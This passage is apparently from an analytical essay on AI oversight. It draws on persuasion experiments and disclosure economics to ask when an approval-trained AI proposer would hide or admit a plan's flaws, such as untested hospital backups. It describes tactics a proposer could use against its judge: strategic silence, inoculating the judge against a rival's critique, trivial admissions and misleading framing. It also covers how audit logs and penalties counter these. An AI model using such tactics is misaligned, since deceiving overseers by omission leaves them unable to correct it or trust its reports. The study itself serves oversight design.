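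*The impact of refutation on credibility* describes one of the few experiments that directly compare answered and unanswered drawbacks. 853 Flemish teenagers each read one of eight messages against binge drinking or marijuana. Every message admitted something in favor of the behavior, and half of them then refuted it. When the arguments against binge drinking were rational, refutation raised the message's credibility from 4.31 to 5.16 on a seven-point scale. When they were emotional, it made no significant difference. For marijuana, refutation helped somewhat, but only when the arguments were emotional.

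The teenagers' answers also suggest that credibility can matter little to what people do. Those who found a message more credible liked it much more (a correlation of .52) but were barely less inclined to drink or smoke (−.07).

### How well an average predicts a single case

O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at sidedness as one of 30 choices in writing a persuasive message, such as whether to use humor or tell a story. Across 1,149 studies, the typical choice had an effect of about .10. They compare this small effect to a difference of 3 points on a persuasiveness scale that works like IQ scores, with an average of 100.

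Their more important finding is that the effects vary greatly between studies. For each choice they calculated a prediction interval, the range in which 95% of similar future studies should fall. For two-sided messages it runs from −.277 to .273. Among the judges above, the next two-sided message might win 64 approvals in 100 where silence would win 36, or the reverse.

Some of this spread comes from mixing answered and unanswered drawbacks, but sorting studies by such conditions helped less than one might expect. Across all the choices, O'Keefe and Hoeken found 52 statistically significant averages, each for a single condition, and 49 had prediction intervals that included both gains and losses. They advise message writers to choose the form that does better on average and accept that it will sometimes be the wrong choice.

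The small effects also cast doubt on the individual experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of .10, a researcher needs about 780 participants, but the median study in the review had 161. Studies that happened to find larger effects may also have been more likely to be published, in which case even the small averages are too high.

Admitting a weakness can make a message less persuasive. In the experiments reported in *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages*, Liekefett and Becker (2026) tried to change the minds of 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. In the last experiment, some participants read only the scientific consensus, which is that homeopathy works no better than a placebo. Others also read that a few individual studies had found in its favor. Three of the four two-sided versions were significantly less persuasive than the consensus alone,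 and the fourth was about as persuasive. Liekefett and Becker note that their messages answered the favorable studies only indirectly, by referring to the evidence as a whole, and that a more explicit answer might have helped.

In the least effective version Liekefett and Becker tested, people read the consensus, rated how trustworthy research on homeopathy was, and only then learned about the favorable studies. They compare this to a conversation in which one person presents only the consensus and the other replies with the favorable studies. They argue that a speaker who expects such a reply may do better to mention the studies first, which is a warning to a proposer who is thinking of staying silent. The people who read only the consensus never heard a reply, so their results show how well silence works when nobody brings up the omitted studies.

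This research is little help in predicting the head of IT's decision about the weekend move. But training an AI system involves a great many decisions, and O'Keefe and Hoeken note that small effects can matter a lot over time and at scale. Repeated training can pick up an advantage of a few approvals in every hundred.

### Inoculation

Answering a weakness in advance may also affect how the judge hears the rival. In the early 1960s, the social psychologist William McGuire proposed that people can build resistance to arguments much as they build resistance to a disease when a vaccine exposes them to a weakened germ. He thought that reading a weakened objection, along with a reply to it, would prepare people to resist the full objection later.

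McGuire tested this on beliefs that hardly anyone questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Students had never needed to defend these beliefs, so a strong attack easily shook them. Before the attack, some students read extra arguments for the belief, and others read a few objections with replies. Those who had read the objections held on to the belief better. The protection extended to objections they had not read before, which suggests that they had done more than memorize replies. McGuire argued that a mild threat makes people realize their belief could be attacked, which motivates them to defend it.

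A simple warning can have a similar effect. In *Forewarned and forearmed*, Wood and Quinn (2003) describe Benoit's earlier review of 12 studies, in which people who were warned that a persuasive message was coming were less persuaded by it than people who were not. They add that other reviewers found more mixed results, and that some kinds of warning can make people easier to persuade.

Neither method depends on the belief being true. Dentists now generally recommend brushing twice a day, so McGuire was helping students defend a belief that was at least exaggerated. A proposer could protect a bad plan in the same way. Suppose it writes, "Some reviewers may ask whether the backups are reliable. They have run every night for four years without an error." The head of IT finds this reasonable and asks nothing further. The rival then reports that the maintenance logs contain no record of a test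 restore.

The rival's point is new and much more serious, because it concerns whether the backups can be used at all. But it sounds like one the head of IT has already considered, and a reply is already available. If the proposer had also warned that competitors tend to exaggerate risks, the head of IT might take the rival's report for a sales tactic. The proposer has written nothing false, but has made the rival's correct point harder to believe.

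It is uncertain how strong this effect would be in practice. McGuire chose beliefs that people held without question, while the head of IT has only just heard of the weekend plan and has no long-standing belief to defend. McGuire's students also had nobody to point out weaknesses in the replies they read. A rival that sees the proposer's answer before the judge decides can attack it, for instance by explaining that an error-free backup proves only that the software wrote the files. A rival that has to submit its criticism before seeing the answer can't do this.

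The tactic is also risky for the proposer, because mentioning backups at all may prompt a rival to look into something it would otherwise have missed.

### A small flaw mentioned after the good points

An unanswered flaw sometimes helps, provided it is trivial. *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming* (Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala, 2012) calls this the blemishing effect. In its first experiment, 141 people read an online description of waterproof hiking boots with an orthopedic sole, a five-year warranty and two spare laces. Some then read that the boots came in many colors, and others that they came in only two. To distract half of the participants, the experimenters had them count how often they looked away from the screen. Everyone then rated their interest in buying the boots from 1 to 7.

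| | Many colors | Only two colors |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted readers | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Attentive readers | 4.24 | 3.36 |

Distracted readers liked the boots better with the flaw, while attentive readers liked them less. Ein-Gar and colleagues suggest that people who aren't thinking hard form an opinion from the first good thing they read. A small drawback makes them reconsider, but it is too weak to change their minds, and going back over the good points makes those points seem better. On this account, the flaw has to come after at least one good point. Attentive readers weigh everything together before forming an opinion, so the flaw counts against the boots.

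The experiment had only about 35 people in each group, and both differences barely reached statistical significance. Three further studies, including a field study with real purchases, also support the effect. In an article from Stanford's business school, Shiv said that the effect holds as long as the negative information is minor.

This looks a lot like the hospital proposer's minor admission about unfamiliar screens. *Positively useless*, by Shoham, Moldovan and Steinhart, reports an even closer case. Adding an irrelevant review to a set of positive ones made people like the product more, but only when the review carried a negative label such as a single star. People felt more confident that their information was complete. A complaint about screens is enough to make a judge feel the same way, and a judge who does has less reason to ask what else might be wrong.

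Neither group of researchers tested whether a trivial flaw can distract people from a serious one the seller left out, because the boots and the reviewed products had no hidden defect. The mock-jury researchers did not test this either. But the boot and product-review studies show that a minor admission can raise approval by itself, so a proposer might learn to make one whether or not it has anything to hide.

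### Why a proposer would rather answer than admit

When a proposer's reward depends on approval, the ranking of its options is fairly clear from the evidence, at least where no rival raises the flaw. Outside advertising, mentioning a serious weakness and answering it does a little better than silence, and mentioning it without an answer does a little worse. Liekefett and Becker cite research suggesting that the answer matters most when the drawback concerns something the audience cares about, which fits the blemishing results. A proposer could mention the unfamiliar screens without a reply, but it would want one for the backups.

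This is a problem for anyone who hopes competition will produce candid disclosure. The head of IT learns exactly what is wrong from the plainest version, "Nobody has ever tested restoring these records from backup," but that version tends to win the fewest approvals. Training on approval would push the proposer to add something after it.

A judge should often want to hear a speaker answer the weakness they admit. O'Keefe argues in his 2002 paper that a responsible speaker faces objections and tries to answer them, and he is pleased to find that doing so also persuades. If the proposer admits the flaw and adds that staff will test a restore on Thursday, the head of IT can make a better decision than with either fact alone.

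O'Keefe's conclusion holds only if the answers are good, and the meta-analyses don't separate sound answers from plausible ones. O'Keefe and Hoeken's review offers some evidence that quality matters, since strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones (.19) than answering an objection had over ignoring it. O'Keefe also notes that the advantage of strong arguments grows when people pay closer attention. But experimenters have often chosen their strong arguments by asking test readers which they found convincing. "Four years without an error" would probably convince most people, though perhaps not a head of IT who has seen a restore fail. AI judges might respond differently.

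The good answer also takes more work. The proposer has to change its plan, find staff for Thursday and accept that the move may not happen if it promises a test restore, while mentioning four years without an error takes only a sentence. If the judge can't tell which answer is sound, both earn the same approval, and training on approval won't teach the proposer to give the harder one.

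## When the threat of exposure makes disclosure worthwhile

A proposer trained on approval has little reason to mention the untested backups if nobody else can find out about them. If a rival might find out, the proposer has to compare a certain loss from admitting the flaw with a larger loss that may not happen. Suppose admitting the flaw leads to a loss of A, exposure by the rival leads to a loss of E, and the rival has probability q of finding the flaw and being able to prove it. The average loss from staying silent is qE, so admitting the flaw is better when A is less than qE.

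Suppose that admitting the flaw lowers the plan's chance of approval by 10 percentage points and exposure by the rival lowers it by 25. Admitting the flaw improves the plan's chances if q, the probability that the rival exposes it, is above 10/25, or 0.4. The proposer should therefore admit the flaw if the head of IT gives the rival the maintenance logs, when q might be 0.9, but not if the rival sees only the plan, when q might be 0.05.

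Suppose also that a judge who understood the flaw perfectly would take off 20 points. The head of IT gives the flaw too little weight after an admission and too much after an exposure, and the proposer's reason to disclose depends on these mistakes. If the head of IT took off 20 points either way, silence would always be at least as good as disclosure, because the proposer would lose those points only if the rival exposed the flaw. If the head of IT corrected only the leniency toward admissions, the probability of exposure above which disclosure is worthwhile would double from 0.4 to 20/25, or 0.8. Bringing it back to 0.4 would take a 50-point deduction after exposure. The extra 30 points need not distort the decision if the head of IT gives the plan the mark it deserves and penalizes the proposer separately for hiding the flaw.

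The same comparison applies to the proposer's other options. Fixing the flaw makes sense only if the effort is worth fewer points than both A and qE. With q at 0.2, silence loses 5 points on average, so even a modest repair may not be worthwhile. Favorable framing works like an admission with a smaller penalty. If a vague line about follow-up checks loses only 4 points, it beats silence whenever q is above 0.16. It also always beats candid disclosure, unless the rival can show the judge that the wording was misleading.

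### Why silence can count against a proposer

The rule assumes that the judge infers nothing from a proposer's silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why a judge should draw inferences from silence, Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Their argument implies that, under the right conditions, proposers would disclose nearly everything even without a rival.

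Suppose the proposer has evidence about whether the weekend move would work, and can show or withhold it but can't fake it. Before seeing it, the head of IT gives the move a 0.5 chance of working. The evidence would lead a reasonable person to some probability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The proposer wants the head of IT's estimate to be as high as possible.

If proposers never showed their evidence, the head of IT would learn nothing from silence, and the figure would stay at 0.5. Any proposer with evidence above 0.5, say 0.7, would then gain by showing it. Once they all do, a silent proposer must have evidence below 0.5, so the head of IT should lower the figure for silence to the average of what remains, 0.25. Proposers between 0.25 and 0.5 then have a reason to show their evidence, which lowers the figure for silence to 0.125, and so on, until only a proposer with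 the worst possible evidence has nothing to gain by showing it. Economists call this unraveling.

Unraveling depends on a judge who works out what silence implies. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), concluded that a judge who does this, and who is well informed about the issue and what the parties want, may not need competition between them. If the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough to bring out all the information. Experiments are needed to find out how real judges interpret silence.

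In 1985 Ronald Dye pointed out another weakness. A judge often can't tell whether a silent proposer is hiding something or has nothing to disclose. The hospital's proposer may never have opened the maintenance logs, and it can't prove that it didn't see something. A proposer that knows of a problem can therefore stay silent and be taken for one that doesn't.

### How bad the news must be before a proposer hides it

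Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a formula for what a judge should believe after silence in Dye's setting. The judge has to average over the two possible reasons for it. With probability 1 − p, the proposer has no evidence, and the judge's figure should stay at its starting value, π. With probability p, the proposer has evidence, and it stays silent if that evidence falls below some threshold t. Write F for the chance that evidence falls below t, and m for the average of the evidence below t. The judge's figure after silence is then:

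[(1 − p)π + pFm] / [(1 − p) + pF]

The proposer gains by showing any evidence better than this figure and hiding anything worse, so the threshold t equals the figure. In the hospital example, π is 0.5, F is t, and m is t/2. If the proposer has evidence half the time, p is 0.5 and the condition simplifies to t² + 2t = 1, so t is about 0.414.

An example with 1,000 proposers confirms this. Of these, 500 have no evidence, and their plans work half the time. Another 207 have evidence that their plan's chance of working is below 0.414, and the average chance in this group is 0.207. All 707 stay silent, and their plans work with an average probability of 0.414, so the judge should assign that probability to any silent proposer's plan.

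If the proposer has evidence nine times out of ten (p = 0.9), silence looks much more suspicious, and the threshold falls to 0.240, so the proposer admits worse news. Suppose that untested backups lower the weekend move's chance of working to 0.35. The proposer admits them when p is 0.9 but not when p is 0.5, although no rival threatens the proposer and nobody will punish it.

Raising p may be one of the easiest ways to get AI proposers to disclose weaknesses. A hospital can keep a record of every file an AI system opens. If the head of IT can see that the proposer read the maintenance logs, the proposer can no longer appear not to have seen them. This only works if the head of IT checks the record and has some idea of what the logs might contain.

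### Penalties for hiding and costs of telling

Both disclosing and withholding information can lead to losses. Kartik and colleagues use the term "disclosure cost" for a loss that comes from the act of disclosing. A company facing a lawsuit has to pay lawyers to sort through its documents, and a drinks company that lists its ingredients may give away its recipe. A concealment cost is a loss that comes from withholding, such as a guilty conscience or a fine after an auditor finds out. In January 2015, for example, the US road safety agency fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. The proposer cares about the difference between the two costs.

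Suppose the proposer has evidence half the time, and costs are measured on the same scale as the judge's estimate. A concealment cost of 0.1 lowers the threshold for disclosure from 0.414 to 0.318, because the proposer will show evidence up to 0.1 worse than the judge's estimate when the proposer stays silent. The proposer would then admit the untested backups, at 0.35. A disclosure cost of 0.1 instead raises the threshold to 0.518, so the proposer hides some evidence that would have raised the judge's estimate above 0.5.

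Leniency toward admitted flaws has the same effect on the proposer as a penalty for hiding them. If the head of IT added 0.1 to the figure of every proposer that volunteered its evidence, the threshold would also fall to 0.318. But the decisions would differ, because leniency leaves the head of IT with a figure for the plan that is 0.1 too high, while a penalty leaves the correct one. The experiments on stealing thunder suggest that people are often lenient in this way without meaning to be.

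The penalty must be large to make every proposer disclose its evidence. If every proposer with evidence showed it, the head of IT would conclude that a silent proposer had none and go back to a figure of 0.5. A proposer with the worst possible evidence, at 0, would then gain 0.5 by keeping quiet, so only a penalty of at least 0.5 would make it speak. A dishonest proposer can gain more from silence when proposers as a group are more honest, because the judge has more reason to trust silence.

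Disclosure costs do not always prevent unraveling, in which everyone discloses. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) study senders whose costs vary and are hidden from their audience. They treat Dye's setting as a special case in which a sender without evidence has an infinite disclosure cost. Everyone may still disclose despite a moderate cost if very bad outcomes are common enough, because the audience would then take silence as a sign of disaster. If hospitals often lost all their records in moves like this one, a proposer with an ordinary flaw would have good reason to disclose it.

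### A rival with the same evidence

A rival that has read the same maintenance logs seems to be the strongest threat a proposer could face. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarizes Milgrom and Roberts' result for this case, which is that the whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, at least one party wants it known and can prove it. The slow plan's proposer wants the head of IT to know about the backups, and the weekend plan's proposer would want the same for a successful test. The head of IT therefore learns the truth either way, without having to interpret anyone's silence.

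Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) also favors hearing from opposing parties. Shin compares an arbitrator who hears both sides with one who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as the two sides together. The arbitrator who hears both sides does better because he can choose who has the burden of proof. The head of IT could do the same by assuming there has been no successful test restore unless someone shows one, and telling the proposers so.

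These results concern what the judge learns, not what the proposer admits. Kartik and colleagues consider two opposed parties, each of whom may have no evidence, but who have the same evidence if both have any. When disclosure and concealment cost nothing, each party discloses strictly less than it would if the other were absent.

In the hospital example, suppose the proposer and the rival each have an independent 0.5 chance of having seen the logs. The proposer's threshold then rises from 0.414 to 0.5, so it discloses only evidence that helps its plan, and the rival discloses only evidence that hurts it. If neither speaks, the head of IT's figure stays at 0.5. If the proposer has evidence that supports 0.45 and discloses it, the figure falls to 0.45. If it keeps quiet, the figure falls to 0.45 only if the rival has also seen the evidence, and otherwise stays at 0.5. Silence can't hurt the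 proposer, because exposure lowers the figure no more than admission would.

In this example the judge still learns more than it would from the proposer alone, because the rival reports the bad news that the proposer hides. But under competition both act as advocates, and neither is candid. If both had seen the logs with probability 0.9, the proposer's threshold would rise further, from 0.240 to 0.5. A well-informed rival with no penalty attached therefore makes things worse for a judge who wants proposers to state the downsides of their own plans.

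If each side has a 0.5 chance of having evidence and incurs a penalty of 0.1 for hiding it, the proposer's threshold falls to 0.300, slightly below the 0.318 it would be without a rival.

### A rival with its own evidence

A rival may instead have its own evidence, for instance from restoring a copy of the hospital's backups on its own machines. Kartik and colleagues assume that what the rival finds depends on whether the plan would work, not on what the proposer found. The rival's effect then depends only on the costs of disclosing and concealing. If both are free, the rival doesn't change what the proposer discloses. The rival makes the proposer disclose more if concealing is costly, and less if disclosing is costly.

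The explanation rests on a theorem the same economists proved in *Information Validates the Prior* (2020). If Anne and Bob disagree about how likely something is, Anne expects that, on average, new evidence will move Bob's opinion toward hers, and Bob expects it to move Anne's toward his. If Anne is fairly sure that it will rain tomorrow and Bob doubts it, Anne expects tomorrow's weather to persuade him.

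To see how this affects the proposer, suppose the rival's test has a 50% chance of showing for certain whether the move would work, and otherwise shows nothing. We start with the concealment cost of 0.1.

1. Without the rival, a proposer with evidence at the threshold of 0.318 is indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet. Silence leaves the head of IT at 0.418, which is 0.1 too optimistic, and this exactly makes up for the penalty.
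2. The proposer knows that the move has only a 0.318 chance of working. If the rival's test settles the matter, the judge's figure will go to 1 with probability 0.318 and to 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.318.
3. Since the test works half the time, the proposer now expects silence to leave the head of IT at 0.368, halfway between 0.318 and 0.418.
4. After the penalty, silence is worth 0.268. Speaking is still worth 0.318, so the proposer speaks.

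Proposers with somewhat worse evidence make the same calculation, and the threshold falls to 0.228. The rival makes silence less attractive because silence had been giving the head of IT too good an impression, which the proposer expects the test to correct.

With a disclosure cost of 0.1, silence makes the head of IT underestimate a proposer at the threshold of 0.518. That proposer ends up with 0.418 whether it stays silent or shows its evidence and bears the cost. Once there is a test, the proposer can expect the rival's test to raise the head of IT's estimate after silence to 0.468 on average. It therefore stays silent, and the threshold rises to 0.628. When messages are free, the head of IT's estimate after silence matches the threshold proposer's own, so the proposer doesn't expect the test to raise or lower it.

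The table gives the proposer's threshold in each case. A lower number means that it admits worse news.

| | No rival | Rival that may have the same evidence | Rival with its own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages are free | 0.414 | 0.500 | 0.414 |
| Hiding costs 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.300 | 0.228 |
| Telling costs 0.1 | 0.518 | 0.600 | 0.628 |

Here, the penalty for hiding a weakness affects the proposer's candor more than the rival does. Neither kind of rival makes the proposer more candid without that penalty.

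Kartik and colleagues also show that adding a rival can leave the judge worse off. In their example, evidence can support only the figures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, each party has evidence 80% of the time, and the disclosure cost is 0.36. A single proposer discloses its evidence when it supports 0.7 or 1. With an opponent, each side discloses only evidence that settles the question in its favor, and the judge's average squared error rises from 0.1864 to 0.19. This increase is small even though the disclosure cost is large, and an AI system can write a sentence about backups with very little effort. A high disclosure cost for an AI proposer would have to come from something else, such as a rival that copies whatever it reveals or a judge who dislikes long proposals.

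These results assume that a proposer values every increase in the judge's figure equally, but the hospital's proposer may care only whether the figure is high enough for approval. Kartik and colleagues show that the rival's effect can reverse under some other preferences, so the directions in the table do not always hold.

The models also assume that a rival can hide evidence but can't invent it. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024), in *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, study managers who decide what to disclose while a second source, such as social media, also reports on their company. Investors can't tell whether its reports are accurate or baseless. Managers disclose less than they would without the second source, although investors may still know more overall because some of the reports are true. The false reports are random noise, but a rival that sometimes made up flaws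 might discourage disclosure in a similar way.

### When two plans compete

A rival with its own plan also has its own facts to reveal or hide. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company either reveals nothing or lets every patient find out whether its drug works well for them. The table shows the shares of all patients who buy from company 1 and company 2, in that order.

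| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Both companies would sell more if both revealed, because the demanding patients buy only when they have information. But each sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does. A company that reveals loses every patient for whom its drug doesn't work well, and those who always buy something go to its competitor. So neither reveals anything, and patients learn less than they would if the companies colluded.

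The result changes if each company can also reveal facts about the other's drug. Company 2 would tell patients about drug 1, since this raises its own share from 25% to 40%, and company 1 would tell them about drug 2 in return. Full disclosure is then an equilibrium.

Gentzkow and Kamenica generalize this into a test. Competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the parties want, only if each party alone could reveal as much as all of them together. An open agency in which each AI system can investigate only its own plan fails this test. Giving every proposer the same files and the same power to test rival plans would come much closer to passing. In this model, however, the companies choose how much to reveal before they know the results, while the hospital's proposer has already seen the logs.

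Having more competitors can also lead a party to disclose. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) models several parties that each disclose information about the quality of their own proposal. As the number of parties grows, each discloses more, and with infinitely many, each discloses everything. The drug example shows one reason. With three silent companies, each would get about 17% of patients, and any one of them could get 20% by revealing. A proposal that looks average seldom wins against many rivals, so a party has less to lose by letting the judge see exactly how good its proposal is. *Competition in Information Disclosure*, a paper on a similar model, finds that a party also discloses more when its opponent is stronger.

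That is encouraging for teams that run 15 coding agents on a project, but agents working on the same project often share weaknesses. *Competitive Disclosure of Correlated Information* (2021) analyzes two competing proposals whose qualities tend to go together, so news about one is also news about the other. The hospital's plans are like this if both depend on the same backups. A slow move also needs a way to recover a department's records when something goes wrong, so its proposer would damage their own plan by pointing out that the backups are untested, though perhaps less than the rival plan. Both proposers might therefore prefer not to mention the backups. A critic with no plan of its own doesn't have this reason to keep quiet.

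### Who speaks first

Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when parties take turns, everyone may stay quiet. A party may hold back something it would like the judge to know because another would respond by revealing something worse for its own case. For example, the rival might not mention the backups if it expected the weekend proposer to answer that the old system may not survive a slow move.

*Sequential Persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2019) gives an example in which the order of speaking determines how much the judge learns. In hospital terms, suppose the head of IT is the judge and initially gives the weekend move a 0.5 chance of working. The head of IT rejects the move if that chance falls below 1/3, approves it if the chance rises above 2/3, and runs a trial with one department if it is in between. A consultant who would manage the trial prefers a trial, then approval, then rejection.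 The proposer prefers approval, then rejection, then a trial. Both can arrange tests that reveal as much or as little as they choose.

If the consultant goes last, it can respond to any remaining doubt with a further test that leads to a trial at least some of the time. The proposer, going first, can then avoid a trial only with a test that settles the question completely, so the head of IT learns the truth. If the proposer goes last, it can use a test to change the head of IT's estimate of the chance that the move will work. It can shift any estimate between 0 and 2/3 to either 0 or 2/3, and 2/3 is just enough for approval. The consultant can't prevent this. The head of IT ends up at 2/3 and approves three times out of four, although the move would work only half the time.

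Li and Norman prove that adding a party who speaks before everyone else can't make the result less informative, but adding one who speaks later sometimes does. They also find that taking turns never produces more information than having everyone speak at once, and that extra rounds of rebuttal mostly add nothing.

This seems to conflict with the earlier point that a rival should see the proposer's answers before responding so that it can attack bad ones, but the parties in this model can't mislead anyone. They decide only how much to reveal, and the judge interprets it perfectly. A rebuttal is useful when a judge might accept "four years without an error" as proof that a restore would work, and the judge in this model wouldn't make that mistake.

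### Bad news, some of the time

In most of these models the threat of exposure comes at a single moment, but companies live with it for years. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia, after four employees told the government about studies the company had concealed. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) examines when a manager under this kind of threat would admit bad news.

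In the simplest model, a company starts out sound and may later develop a permanent problem, which only the manager sees. The stock price is the market's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the company is still sound. Admitting the problem costs nothing in itself, but the price then falls to zero. If the manager hides it, outside news may reveal it, in which case the manager pays a fine. As the manager stays silent, the price drifts down because a hidden problem becomes more likely.

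The manager hides bad news as long as the stock price is higher than the expected fine. This is the rule A < qE again, with the stock price as the cost of admission, so someone with a good reputation has the most to lose by confessing. Suppose outside news reveals a hidden problem at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the fine equals what the manager would earn in a year at the top price of 1. The expected fine is then 0.5 a year, so the manager says nothing while the price is above 0.5.

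When the price reaches 0.5, managers with bad news in equilibrium confess at random, just often enough to hold the price there. If they all confessed at that point, investors would take silence as proof that a company was sound, its price would jump, and managers with bad news would want to keep quiet. If none confessed, the price would keep falling until hiding was no longer worth the risk of a fine. If problems strike sound companies at a rate of 0.3 a year, Marinovic and Varas' formula gives a confession rate of 0.1 a year. Outside news is then five times as likely as the manager to reveal the problem.

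Raising the fine by 60% brings the expected fine to 0.8 a year and the confession rate to 1 a year, twice the rate of outside exposure. Managers also begin to confess at a price of 0.8, before their reputation has fallen as far.

This pattern arises when good news is expensive to prove. The threat of a fine then makes managers less inclined to prove it, because investors already take silence as a good sign. If good news is cheap to prove, healthy companies prove it, and investors can infer that the silent ones are unhealthy.

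Managers wait even longer when problems can go away. A manager who hopes the company will recover before anyone notices has a reason to risk a fine for a while. Marinovic and Varas call this gambling for resurrection. The hospital's proposer could gamble in the same way by leaving the untested backups out of its plan and hoping that someone tests a restore before the move.

Marinovic and Varas then replace the outside news with a whistle-blower who decides how hard to look for hidden problems. Looking costs money, and the whistle-blower is rewarded only for proving that the company hid something. If the search costs a fifth of the reward, it is worth starting only once the price has fallen to 0.8, when there is a 20% chance that the company is hiding something. Some managers must therefore go on hiding bad news, however large the fine. If they all confessed, the whistle-blower would have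 nothing to find and would stop looking, which would make hiding safe again.

An AI rival that earns a reward only for exposing flaws is in the same position as the whistle-blower. If the hospital's proposers became reliably candid, the rival would gain nothing by reading the maintenance logs, and training would teach it to skip them. The head of IT could avoid this by having a critic read the logs for every plan, even when it expects to find nothing.

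## What people and companies reveal when others may expose them

In theory, a proposer with evidence it cannot fake will show nearly all of it, because a careful judge assumes that anything withheld is bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. A sender privately sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or sends a blank, but can't lie. A receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when the guess is closer to the truth. The sender is like a proposer who knows how good its plan is, and the receiver is like the judge.

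In theory, receivers would guess 1 when they saw a blank, so every sender with a 2 or more would reveal it. In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers and hid low ones because they expected receivers to overestimate hidden numbers, and on average that expectation was correct.

Senders could gain by staying silent in an experiment from *Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019). Sheth had 173 people, mostly undergraduates, play 30 rounds of almost the same game without learning the results between rounds. When one sender faced one receiver, receivers guessed 2.29 on average if the sender hid the number, while the hidden numbers averaged 1.85. Under Sheth's payoff rule, a sender with a 2 earned about 17 points by revealing it, and about 38 by hiding it from a receiver who then guessed 2.5. Senders with a 2 hid it three times out of four.

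Generous receivers only partly explain why people withhold information. In an earlier experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, a computer played the receiver, so nobody could hope to fool it, yet some people still withheld what they should have revealed. They may not have thought far enough ahead to see that others' disclosures would make their own silence look bad.

Receivers can learn to be more suspicious. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting only when they did not get repeated feedback, and in several older experiments players moved toward full disclosure with practice. A head of IT who approves many plans and later finds out what each one left out should become harder to fool, but one who approves a single records move and hears of the untested backup only if something goes wrong has no chance to learn.

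### Adding a competitor

Sheth also ran a version with two senders, who each saw their own number and decided whether to reveal it. The receiver guessed both numbers and named a preferred sender, who had a 75% chance of being the only sender to earn anything that round. The table shows how often senders revealed each number.

| Number | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 8.7% |
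| 2 | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 98.2% |

Competition led senders to reveal more middling numbers but hardly any more of the worst ones. Revealing even a 2 made sense, because receivers nearly always preferred a sender who revealed a number to one who sent a blank. Receivers were no more suspicious of blanks than before. They guessed 2.23 on average for a blank, although the hidden numbers now averaged only 1.62. They still earned more overall, because they had to guess less often.

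The hospital's case differs from Sheth's experiment in two important ways. Sheth's receivers earned money for accuracy, so they did better knowing that a number was 2 than not knowing the number. The hospital's head of IT wants a good plan, and may well prefer one with no stated flaws to one with a disclosed flaw. Sheth's senders also could not reveal each other's numbers, so the experiment shows the effect of rivalry when rivals cannot expose each other.

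Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, gave sellers more room to be selective. An earlier account of the project, Zhang (2018), in *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams*, describes the design. Each seller has a product worth between 200 and 1,000 and ten pieces of evidence about it, which are numbers scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 100. The seller chooses which of them, if any, to show the buyer, and the buyer does best by bidding what she thinks the product is worth. In one version a buyer faces a single seller, and in the other four sellers compete and each buyer picks one.

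A buyer who takes the evidence at face value can badly overestimate the item's value. If a seller shows the best five numbers out of ten, their average will typically be about 74 too high. In some rounds, sellers could secretly buy five more numbers, and the average of the best five out of fifteen would be about 103 too high. Sellers mostly showed their most favorable evidence, and buyers lowered their bids to allow for this, but often not by enough.

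When four sellers competed, they showed more of their evidence, but buyers also became less suspicious of what was missing, which cancelled the benefit. Penczynski and colleagues traced the drop in suspicion to how the situation was described, since calling it competitive was enough to change how buyers bid. They compare it to the Peltzman effect, in which people who feel safer take more risks. If this carries over, a head of IT who knows that a rival has gone through the weekend plan may read it less carefully than if there were no rival. Buyers became more careful when they were told that sellers might have bought extra evidence.

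### Two things to hide

Real plans have several features, and a proposer can disclose some and withhold others. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, studied this by giving some senders two independently drawn numbers instead of one. These senders could reveal both, one or neither, and receivers guessed each number separately. A receiver who sees only one number should be especially suspicious about the missing one.

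Senders expected receivers to be suspicious of hidden numbers, and they revealed more bad news as a result. They revealed a 1 or a 2 in 16.5% of cases with one number and in 33.4% with two. But receivers were not suspicious, and their guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3, the average of all the numbers, as if senders hid them at random.

People were more candid here than their own interests required, because they overestimated the judge. A proposer trained on approval might not make this mistake for long, since its training would reflect how judges responded. Human disclosure rates may therefore slightly overstate how much AI proposers would disclose.

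### Short sellers and vaguer bad news

A short seller borrows a company's shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. Short sellers profit when bad news comes out, so they play much the same role for a company as the rival does for the hospital's proposer. In 2005, a change in US rules made short sellers a greater threat to an almost random group of companies.

American exchanges had long restricted short selling while a share price was falling. Under Regulation SHO, the Securities and Exchange Commission ranked the stocks in an index of about 3,000 companies by trading volume and suspended these restrictions for every third one from May 2005 to August 2007. The selection had nothing to do with a company's news or honesty, so researchers can compare how disclosure changed at the chosen companies, known as pilot firms, with how it changed at the rest over the same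 period.

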